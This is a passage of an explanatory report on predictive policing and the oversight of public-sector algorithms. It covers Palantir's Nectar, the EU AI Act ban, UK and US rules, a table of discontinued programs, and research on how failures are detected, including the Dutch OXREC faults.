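Much of the British argument is now about software that joins police databases together. Twelve of the 43 forces in England and Wales have used Project Nectar, a tool from Palantir. Amin (2026) reports in *Revealed* that five of them, all in the East Midlands, are leaving the project after a two-year Home Office-funded pilot. Ian Green, an assistant chief constable for the regional unit that ran the pilot, said the decision followed "scoping work", consideration of funding and an "assessment of what it would deliver". Two MPs took this as proof that the software does not work. Green did not say that, but his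 answer suggests that the unit did not expect enough benefit to justify continuing.

The other seven forces, in the east of England, have used Nectar under a separate pilot led by Bedfordshire Police, which has spent £3.6 million on it. Bedfordshire's data protection assessment covers information on people's race, religion, sex life, political opinions and genetics. Internal documents also show that the force wanted profiles of individuals, including suspects and those "about to commit a criminal offence". The documents do not establish that the software can identify such people, or that officers have acted on a forecast.

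Palantir defends Nectar by saying it only organises data that a police force already holds. Germany's constitutional court did not consider such software harmless on that ground, because it treated combining stored records as an intrusion in itself.

In May 2026, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million deal between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police. Palantir is suing, and its other work in Britain continues. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones.

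The Ministry of Justice has looked for characteristics that raise a person's risk of killing someone. In April 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about this research, then called the Homicide Prediction Project. The researchers used data from the probation service and police forces, and the documents listed markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. Statewatch alleged that the data included people with no criminal convictions. The ministry denied this and said the project was only research. Nobody has shown that officials used its results to make a decision about an individual.

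If they ever did, false alarms would be an even bigger problem than for the West Midlands violence model, because homicide is rarer than serious violence with a gun or knife.

Forecasting where crime will happen also remains government policy. In August 2025, ministers announced £4 million for prototypes of an AI crime map, which they want fully operational by 2030. A national hub called PoliceAI followed in June 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), the hub could free up 3,000 officers by speeding up investigations and paperwork, so that gain is not an argument for predicting crime.

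A traffic stop exposed the US Border Patrol units that use financial data, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identifies two of them, in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. One night in May, a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant stopped Kyle Olson, who was driving home to Wisconsin from the licensed cannabis farm where he worked in California, and told him that his licence plate was "a little bit obstructed". Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a drug charge over the marijuana in his car.

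Olson learned the rest from a document he received during the court case. In it, a Border Patrol agent described reviewing databases and passing leads to local police. According to the passage Techdirt reproduces, the agent had seen signs of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

The document is strong evidence that the team exists and that it prompted this stop. Techdirt also claims that the agency collects bank records in bulk and feeds them to a computer, but this is unproven. The quoted passages describe an agent looking through databases and mention neither bulk collection nor an algorithm. Border Patrol defended the practice to reporters, but *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, by the American privacy group EPIC, criticises the agency for not explaining how it got the data.

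The lead was right in the sense that Olson had marijuana in the car. But nobody outside the agency knows how many of its leads are wrong, and wrong leads are hard to discover. Olson found out about the lead because prosecutors charged him. When officers find nothing, they can let the driver go with a warning about a licence plate, and the driver has no reason to suspect another reason for the stop.

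### What the European ban covers

The best-known restriction on predictive policing is in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 5(1)(d), as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), prohibits supplying or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely behavior. The European Commission's *AI Act* page shortens this to "Individual criminal offence risk assessment or prediction", which makes the ban sound much wider than it is.

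Most disputes will probably be about the word "solely". The ban does not apply when software supports an officer's own assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime. A police force might try to escape the ban by adding a token input or having an officer approve every score. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any extra element must be "real, substantial, and meaningful" to avoid the ban. But Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to judge each case separately.

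Several kinds of prediction remain lawful. Police can forecast crime by location if they do not profile individuals. The ban covers only criminal offences, so a fraud detection system like the Dutch SyRI could fall outside it if national law treats false claims as an administrative matter. Predicting who will become a victim of crime is also outside the ban. Systems used exclusively for national security are exempt from the whole Act, but the guidelines do not define the boundary between national security and law enforcement. The ban can apply to a private company that predicts individuals' risk of offending at the request of the police.

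The Act also has to count something as an AI system before the ban can apply. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably rules out a simple points table. None of the programs below ran under the Act, and a court could read it differently, but its wording suggests these results:

| Program | Likely position under the ban | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| West Midlands violence model | Probably unlawful | It predicted a first offence of this kind without reference to a specific crime |
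| Chicago's risk models | Arguable | They predicted offending, but mixed it with the risk of being shot |
| Pasco's prolific offenders list | Doubtful | The scoring used points, and analysts made the final choice |
| Operation LASER's list | Probably lawful | People chose every weight in the formula |
| PredPol | Lawful | It forecast places |

The ban would thus have stopped a model that no officer ever used, but might not have covered the list that led Pasco deputies to visit one teenager 21 times. Whether the ban applies depends on how a prediction is made, and the harm in Pasco came from what deputies did afterwards. Other laws, including the privacy rights that decided the SyRI case, would have helped the Pasco families more.

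The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The fine for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which also calls enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized". Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections included the telemarketing industry. No regulator seems to have publicly used Article 5(1)(d) to fine a police force or order one to stop using a system.

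### European duties that start in 2027

The Act classifies many of the police systems it does not ban as "high-risk". This category includes AI that helps assess whether someone will offend or reoffend, and AI that predicts who will become a victim. It does not appear to include forecasts that concern only places, because the police entries on the high-risk list are about assessing people. PredPol would therefore have avoided both the ban and the duties for high-risk systems.

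High-risk systems will need testing, human oversight, automatic logs and an entry in an EU database. These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

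| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on some individual crime prediction |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk police systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems that public authorities use |

The last date comes from Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software. An older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. This gives forces a reason to put off major improvements, even though models like Durham's become less accurate with age.

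The logging duty would have helped in Chicago, where logs could have revealed that officers were still opening expired scores. But the Act requires records of what the software does, not of what officers do on the street, so the logs would not have let the Los Angeles inspectors trace most stops back to LASER.

Agencies must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Chicago's scores were 18-month forecasts, so a police force that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them a year before anyone could check whether the forecasts had come true.

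Most high-risk systems will be registered in a public database, but police, migration and border systems will go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. With a register like that in New Orleans, a regulator would have known about the Palantir software, but the council and defence lawyers would still have had to learn about it from a journalist.

A Dutch case shows why independent checks matter even when people make the final decision. The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether someone would reoffend. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broken privacy law. If that share held for all its uses, it would have been wrong about 11,000 times a year. The justice ministry told the service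 to fix OxRec or stop using it. Such a tool would normally be high-risk and not prohibited, because probation officers use it to support their own assessment of people already convicted.

### What Britain requires

Britain has no equivalent ban. In June 2025 a group of MPs, led by the Green Party's Siân Berry, proposed adding one to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The House of Commons did not adopt their clause.

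The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly affect the public. Police forces can take part voluntarily. If the standard had been compulsory for police, Londoners could have learned which products the Metropolitan Police tested in its early trial. The records would have been less likely to reveal a failure, because each organisation writes its own.

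Parliament has also relaxed a rule on police records. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, officers no longer have to log a justification whenever they consult or disclose personal data in an automated system, though systems still log the time and, where possible, the user's identity. The government argued that someone misusing a database would be unlikely to record the real reason. That is a fair point about misconduct, but without the reasons honest officers would have recorded, an auditor faces the same gap as the inspectors in Los Angeles.

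Stronger oversight may be coming. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies". It would advise on standards and could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. Police would also have to follow a new legal code and use technologies that have passed independent tests for bias by age, gender or race.

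These are still plans. Their wording is broad enough to include crime prediction, but the government promised a specific law only for facial recognition. Outside testing would have helped in Bristol before the source code went missing, but Kent Police could not have learned from bias tests alone whether PredPol reduced crime. A watchdog also has to be willing to use its powers, and the Information Commissioner held back with the Gangs Violence Matrix.

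### What American agencies and cities require

In March 2024, the White House told federal agencies to test AI that could affect people's rights under realistic conditions, weigh its costs against its benefits and seek public feedback. Thomas notes that the policy listed several kinds of predictive policing among these uses. The Trump administration replaced the policy in April 2025. The new version still requires testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring for "high-impact" AI, but lets agencies waive these requirements in some circumstances.

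A cost-benefit analysis could have exposed PredPol's main weakness years earlier, since few of its customers could say what they were getting for their money. But neither policy covers state or local police, who ran every discontinued American program described so far. Border Patrol is a federal agency, so the policy applies to any high-impact AI that its targeting teams use. The policy may not apply when an agent only searches databases by hand.

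The federal government has more influence over local police through its grants, which paid for much of the work in Chicago and Los Angeles. *Senators Demand Justice Department Halt Funding to Predictive Policing Programs* (Sankin, 2024) reports that in 2021 the Justice Department named two police forces that had spent its grants on predictive policing, in Newark, New Jersey, and Alhambra, California. But in 2022 the department admitted that it "does not have specific records" of how many others had done so.

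In January 2024, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the department to stop such grants unless it could ensure that the systems would not have a discriminatory effect. They also asked for an audit of past grants. Chicago's later models went six years without an outside evaluation, which might not have happened if the department had required every recipient to report what it bought and pay for an evaluation.

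A few cities have passed their own bans. After Santa Cruz, New Orleans passed one in December 2020, less than three years after its council learned about Palantir from The Verge. Oakland followed in early 2021. These bans don't help people discover programs they don't already know about.

Another Oakland law addresses that problem by requiring city agencies to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, even as a gift. Under a similar rule, the mayor of New Orleans would have had to bring the Palantir agreement to a public meeting in 2012. Council members might well have approved it, given how worried the city was about murders, but they would have known what to ask about later.

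### Whether to keep these tools or ban them

The Home Office credits fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime there from the year before. The announcement does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, so the fall is weak evidence, like the Pasco sheriff's figures on property crime. Police also use these cameras to find people they already want, so success would not show that software can predict who will commit a crime.

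Kent, Fazel and colleagues make a better argument for keeping some predictive tools. They argue that officers have to decide whom to watch with or without a score, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily than a hunch.

Campaigners for a ban reply that the data are the problem. *End Pre-Crime*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that police records make heavily policed communities look more criminal and that acting on predictions undermines the presumption of innocence. The members of Congress wrote that mounting evidence shows these technologies "do not reduce crime", which somewhat overstates the findings. Most evaluations found no clear effect, but several were too small to detect a modest one. Police have spent years and millions of pounds and dollars on the technologies without good evidence of a benefit.

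Other critics would allow some systems under strict conditions. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for independent testing before and during use, a named person responsible for every decision, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions that affect them. It would also ban any system that cannot produce a traceable record, a condition that alone would have kept LASER from operating as it did.

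Supporters of a ban and supporters of case-by-case rules disagree most about whether police data can ever be good enough. The case for a ban is strong for drug crime, because the records depend on where police patrol, and weaker for car theft, because most victims report it. A blanket ban would ignore this difference. Regulators could instead judge each use separately, but they would need enough staff and independence to reject some.

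The harm a wrong forecast can do also depends on how officials use it. In Newark, they used a map of places that attracted crime to decide which abandoned city properties and vacant lots to turn into parks or affordable housing, according to Sankin. If that forecast was wrong, the city may have put a park in a less suitable place, but it did not stop anyone on the street because of it.

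## Which kinds of oversight exposed the failures, and which ended the programs?

Auditors, reporters, regulators and courts exposed many of the failures in predictive policing, but they rarely ended a program. The police or city officials in charge chose to end ten of the 12 programs in the table below, and only the court in The Hague ordered a program to end.

The Dutch program in the table, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), estimated the risk of particular crimes in 125-metre squares, using recent incidents and the number of known suspects living nearby. Dutch police used it for ten years and phased it out after one of their regular evaluations, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. The Netherlands Court of Audit had criticised the lack of any bias check in CAS more than three years earlier, in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic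 requirements* (2022).

The numbers in brackets are years since first use, rounded to the nearest year.

| Program | First use | Disclosure | Diagnosis | Discontinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Subject List and its successor, Chicago | 2012 | Press, by 2014 (2), and a newspaper's lawsuit, 2017 (5) | RAND, 2016 (4) | Police, as a grant ended, 2019 (7) |
| Operation LASER, Los Angeles | 2011 | Justice Department, 2012 (1), and a community group's lawsuit, 2018 (7) | Inspector general, 2019 (8) | Police, 2019 (8) |
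| PredPol, Los Angeles | 2011 | Developers, by 2015 (4) | None, as the inspector general reached no conclusion | Police, citing cost, 2020 (8) |
| PredPol, Plainfield | By 2018 | Company publicity, date unclear | Reporters, 2023 (5) | Police, citing cost and lack of use, by 2019 (1) |
| Prolific offenders list, Pasco County | 2011 | Sheriff, 2011 (0), and reporters in detail, 2020 (9) | Reporters, 2020 (9) | Sheriff, during a lawsuit, 2021–2022 (10–11) |
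| Palantir software, New Orleans | 2012 | Reporter, 2018 (6) | None | Mayor's office, 2018 (6) |
| Gangs Violence Matrix, London | After the 2011 riots | Amnesty in detail, 2018 (about 7) | Data protection regulator, 2018 (about 7) | Police, after a lawsuit, 2024 (about 12) |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | Published law, 2014 (0) | Court, 2020 (6) | Court, 2020 (6) |
| HART, Durham | 2016 | Police researcher, 2016 (0) | The force's own tests, from 2016 (0) | Police, citing upkeep, 2021 (5) |
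| Violence model, West Midlands | Never used | Ethics committee papers, 2019 | Developers, 2020 | Paused after the committee advised rejection in 2020 |
| Suspect Target Management Plan, New South Wales | 2000 | Unclear | Police conduct commission, 2023 (23) | Police, from 2023 (23) |
| CAS, Netherlands | 2015 | Unclear | Court of Audit, 2022 (7) | Police, 2025 (10) |

In seven of these cases (Chicago, LASER, Pasco, London, SyRI, New South Wales and CAS), outsiders published a serious criticism before or at the time the program ended. Each program ran longer before that criticism, while outsiders lacked usable evidence, than after it. London's list ran for about seven years before the regulator acted and another five afterwards. Chicago's program ran for four years before the criticism and three after.

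How quickly the police responded depended partly on what their critics could ask for and who had to answer them. The Los Angeles inspectors reported to a civilian commission that questioned the police chief in public, and LASER ended within about a month. RAND had no authority over the Chicago police. The British regulator had ample authority, but it asked the police to fix their program rather than end it.

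Reporters and campaigners were best at telling the public that a program existed, or how it really worked. Inspectors with access to internal files were best at finding bad management. The people who built or ran the systems, and The Markup in Plainfield, did most of the checking for accuracy.

### Programs that ended without a finding

Several programs ended over funding or lack of interest before any findings could affect them. Chicago's grant ran out before its inspector general published anything. Plainfield's police had stopped using PredPol about four years before reporters showed how few crimes it had correctly predicted. Durham stopped paying to maintain HART a year before the press reported that it had only narrowly outperformed the force's own officers.

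In August 2023 Dutch police withdrew RTI-G, a tool that estimated whether an individual would become violent, because they doubted it was useful. For the same reason, they cancelled a planned review of its validity (NL Times, 2023). Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* notes that the police had used RTI-G since 2015 without ever evaluating its effectiveness. It also cites a Follow the Money investigation, which found that people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background consistently got higher scores until mid-2017. Withdrawing the tool prevented new scores, but cancelling the review left it unknown how many of the old ones were wrong.

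In Spain, police used software called VeriPol to judge whether robbery reports were false. They ran it on 49,702 complaints in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports*. A University of Valencia report criticised the developers for assuming that 57% of the violent robbery reports they studied were false, a figure that reflected how many robberies went unsolved. In 2019 the police, using VeriPol and other means, classed fewer than 5% of the complaints they checked as false. They surely missed some false reports, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

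Ending a program quietly is easy for the police and may be quick, but it leaves the next force that is offered a similar product with no published account of the program.

### Why governments cancel automated systems

The Data Justice Lab, a British research group, looked for the same pattern across public services. Its report *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Policing and law accounted for 32 of them, and half of those 32 involved agencies that stopped using facial recognition. The researchers found cases by searching news reports and official documents and asking experts for examples, and they studied 12 of them in more detail, including LASER, PredPol, HART and SyRI.

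Governments had already put 31 of the systems into use before cancelling them. They dropped nine after a pilot and three during development, and banned or suspended the other 18 in advance. The researchers could record several reasons for each system:

| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
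| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Agency's concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

These reasons add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, so we can't single out one kind of oversight as the one that works. Almost every case with a critical government review also had critical press coverage.

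In nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action", city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten or so were lawsuits and formal complaints. These helped to stop roughly one system in six, though they may also have worried officials elsewhere.

PredPol's customers also cited effectiveness when they cancelled. The 13 cases of concern about privacy or bias could be an undercount, because officials may find it easier to say that a tool did not work than that it was unfair.

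One of the best examples in the study is the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which tried a forecasting system called PRECOBS, invited independent researchers to evaluate the trial, and used their findings in deciding not to adopt it. Few of the other programs had an outside evaluation while they were still easy to drop.

### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded. The algorithms included chatbots, hiring software and systems for allocating home care as well as police tools. From news articles, court documents and other public sources, the researchers built a timeline for each and found six recurring phases:

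| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that an algorithm exists or may be causing harm |
| Diagnosis | Critics test its outputs or investigate how its owners designed and adopted it |
| Dissemination | Critics publicise what they know |
| Dialogue | The owners answer, ignore or try to discredit them |
| Decision | The owners or a government body keep, repair or abandon the algorithm |
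| Death | The organisation moves to another process, and people seek redress for past decisions |

Campaigns can repeat, skip or reorder phases. The first independent evaluation of Chicago's list came nine months before the Sun-Times obtained the data. In most cases where an organisation had already used the algorithm, ending its use did not lead anyone to reconsider the decisions it had influenced.

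Johnson and colleagues also compared quick endings with slow ones and identified seven factors that affected the speed. An algorithm was dropped sooner when the people it affected were its users and knew it was there. Users of an American eating disorder charity's chatbot could post its harmful advice online, but someone on a police list may not know there is anything to complain about. Public notice before launch, independent testing and press coverage also led to quicker endings. Oregon's child welfare agency, for example, halted a four-year pilot two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. It also helped when the owners had openly stated the algorithm's purpose, because critics could then dispute it.

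Algorithms lasted longer when other processes depended on them, because officials then had to build a replacement. The law also affected how long they lasted, since new bans took less time than challenges under existing law, which could take years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they got a settlement.

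These factors fit the police cases well, but they are more hypotheses than measured effects. The researchers chose campaigns partly because there was enough public material to reconstruct them, so the 24 successes do not mean that 60% of campaigns succeed. They also count PredPol as one abandoned system, even though some cities kept it after others had cancelled. Finally, a severe harm can cause both heavy press coverage and a program's quick end, which makes the coverage seem more influential than it was.

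Public sources also have errors and gaps. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of poor residents, but the court did not count false predictions. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) described a more limited outcome, in which four local authorities had used SyRI to list people for further investigation. Few owners explained why they had abandoned an algorithm, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as shareholder pressure or financial forecasts.

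### The reasons depend on where researchers look

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They then surveyed 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five more that they thought should have been abandoned.

| Factor | Public database (91 systems) | Survey (17 systems) |
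|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

In the survey, the most common reasons were technical: poor data, weak performance, or a problem that turned out to be hard to define. Many of the systems in the survey never reached the public, whereas organisations had already launched 85% of the systems in the database.

The survey is tiny, and its respondents were volunteers who mostly described tools such as chatbots and fraud detection, so it can't establish how often money ends an AI project. Still, there is a large gap between developers' accounts, which focus on data and budgets, and public scandals, which give the impression that ethical criticism ends most systems. In predictive policing, the cases with good internal records, such as Chicago and Durham, look much like the developers' accounts.

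People inside the organisations involved believed that the five systems respondents wanted to abandon had serious problems, but development went ahead anyway.

### Failures that nobody found

A failing program that nobody noticed can't appear in the table of 12 programs, the Data Justice Lab's list of 61 or an incident database.

The record therefore doesn't show the detection rate, meaning the share of failing programs that oversight catches. Suppose outsiders know of 12 failing programs. The detection rate is 80% if 15 programs are failing in total and 10% if 120 are, but the list of known failures is the same in both cases.

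The same problem makes the delays in the table look shorter than they are. A program that has been failing unnoticed for 15 years would raise the average, but it can't be included until someone discovers the failure. The table also doesn't show that reporters are better than auditors at finding failures, since that would require knowing how many faulty programs each group examined without noticing the problem.

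Incident databases do not fill the gap, because most of their entries come from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the data in the AI Incident Database reflect who reports incidents more than how often they occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of harm most likely to be missing, in which a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Harm from a predictive policing map in a small town could go unrecorded in the same way.

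*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that as AI becomes routine, individual incidents may attract less coverage and more may go unreported. A drop in reported failures would therefore not necessarily mean that fewer had occurred.

OXREC, the Dutch probation algorithm, is the strongest evidence that serious failures can stay undiscovered. The country's justice inspectorate examined it in 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, found that three software faults had made every OXREC risk calculation wrong since the algorithm was introduced in 2018. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped, and some of the numbers in them were wrong.

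Many of the wrong calculations still put people in the right risk category. The inspectorate's simulations suggest that about 21% would have ended up in a different one with correct calculations. This figure is more precise than the "quarter" in the inspectorate's press release and lowers the estimate of affected cases from 11,000 a year to roughly 9,000. Most of those ratings were too low. The inspectorate did not investigate how often the errors changed an officer's advice or a judge's sentence.

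OXREC's method was public and fairly simple, and a law professor, Gijs van Dijck, had criticised it in 2020 for possible ethnic profiling. Neither the published method nor his criticism exposed the faults. Finding them required checking the software itself, because it did not follow the published formula.

One case cannot show how common such faults are, and the inspectorate chose OXREC for its importance to probation work. But it found a seven-year-old error in its first investigation, so it has little reason to assume there are no others.

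### How to measure a detection rate

Measuring a detection rate would require a complete register of programs and audits of a random sample. Suppose a country's register lists 400 police algorithms. Auditors pick 40 at random, examine each thoroughly and find that 16 are failing by a standard they set in advance. That suggests about 160 failing programs nationwide. If the public already knew about four of the 16, the detection rate is about 25%.

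With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%. A useful estimate would need a bigger sample or several years of audits. Even this wide range would be more than anyone knows now, and the auditors would also have found 12 new failures.

Auditors have to sample programs at random. If they choose programs that have already attracted complaints, they will find many failures the public knows about and overestimate how well oversight works. They also need access to the software, the logs and the people using the scores, since OXREC would have passed a review of documents alone.

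The Netherlands has come closer to this than most countries, but its experience shows how hard it is to compile a complete register. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 government organisations used or had used 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public Algorithm Register, so a random sample from it would have missed the other 95%. The police reported the most systems, 23. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, and the auditors saw an incentive for them to classify systems as low risk.

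In August 2025 the Dutch government's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025) acknowledged that registration was still insufficient. The organisations reported the figure of 433 themselves, so it could also be too low.

The Court of Audit had earlier found that six of nine algorithms failed basic requirements. This doesn't establish a national failure rate, because nothing indicates that the court chose the nine at random. Some also failed on matters such as who could log in, which has little bearing on whether the output was right.

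Some partial measures require fewer resources. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, the errors that someone catches before they do harm, as airlines' confidential reporting systems do. In policing, officers could record each score they reject and why. Auditors could also plant known errors in a test copy of a system and see whether its operators notice. This would measure how well operators catch those errors, but not how well they catch other kinds.

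### How far the evidence applies to other AI

Several of the problems in these programs are common outside policing. Governments and companies keep other kinds of models secret too. Johnson and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocates cash assistance in Jordan, and officials there will not release the poverty indicators it uses. Missing logs are a problem wherever someone has to connect an algorithm's output to a later decision.

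Harm can also come from how people use a system, as it did in Pasco. Dutch probation staff were meant to treat OXREC as one input among several, but an internal podcast told them that their judgment without it was no better than a coin toss. An officer told this would have been less likely to challenge a suspicious score, and testing the model alone would not have uncovered the podcast.

Many of the police programs were easier to examine than much of today's AI because they used a points table or a regression. An outsider with the inputs could work out roughly what drove the scores, as Posadas did in Chicago. Nobody can do that by hand with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. But anyone can ask a public chatbot thousands of questions and study the answers, which no outsider could do with Chicago's model. Access may matter more than simplicity, since the faults in OXREC's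 simple formula stayed hidden for so long.

Predictive policing models also changed slowly, though Chicago's still changed faster than RAND could evaluate it. A company can update an online AI product much more often, so a single audit would go out of date sooner.

Police officers decided whether to act on a program's scores or maps. Many ignored PredPol's maps, which limited the harm from bad forecasts. But because officers made the decisions, inspectors in Los Angeles could not trace police actions back to the programs' output. An AI system that acts by itself, for example by rejecting an application, removes that human check. However, it can record its output and its action in the same log, which may make it easier for an investigator to establish what caused the harm.

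Public records laws may be the biggest difference. Reporters and campaigners used them in Pasco, Plainfield, Los Angeles and Bristol, but those laws generally do not let them demand a private company's internal files, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, and one of the entries came from OpenAI's own statement about its users.

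Mandatory reporting can produce much better data. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Researchers can compare these totals with the miles driven to see whether the cars became more dangerous or just more common. A reporting rule for police algorithms would depend on someone noticing the error, though, and a wrong risk score is much harder to recognise than a crash.

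Other systems may not end the way many police programs did, either. Police forces dropped software that cost them money and brought little visible benefit. A company has no such reason to withdraw a profitable product that harms people who are not its customers. Organisations also find it hard to give up a system they rely on. The Dutch inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OXREC if the faults could not be fixed quickly, but the probation service warned that this would seriously disrupt its work. The service later announced a temporary stop.
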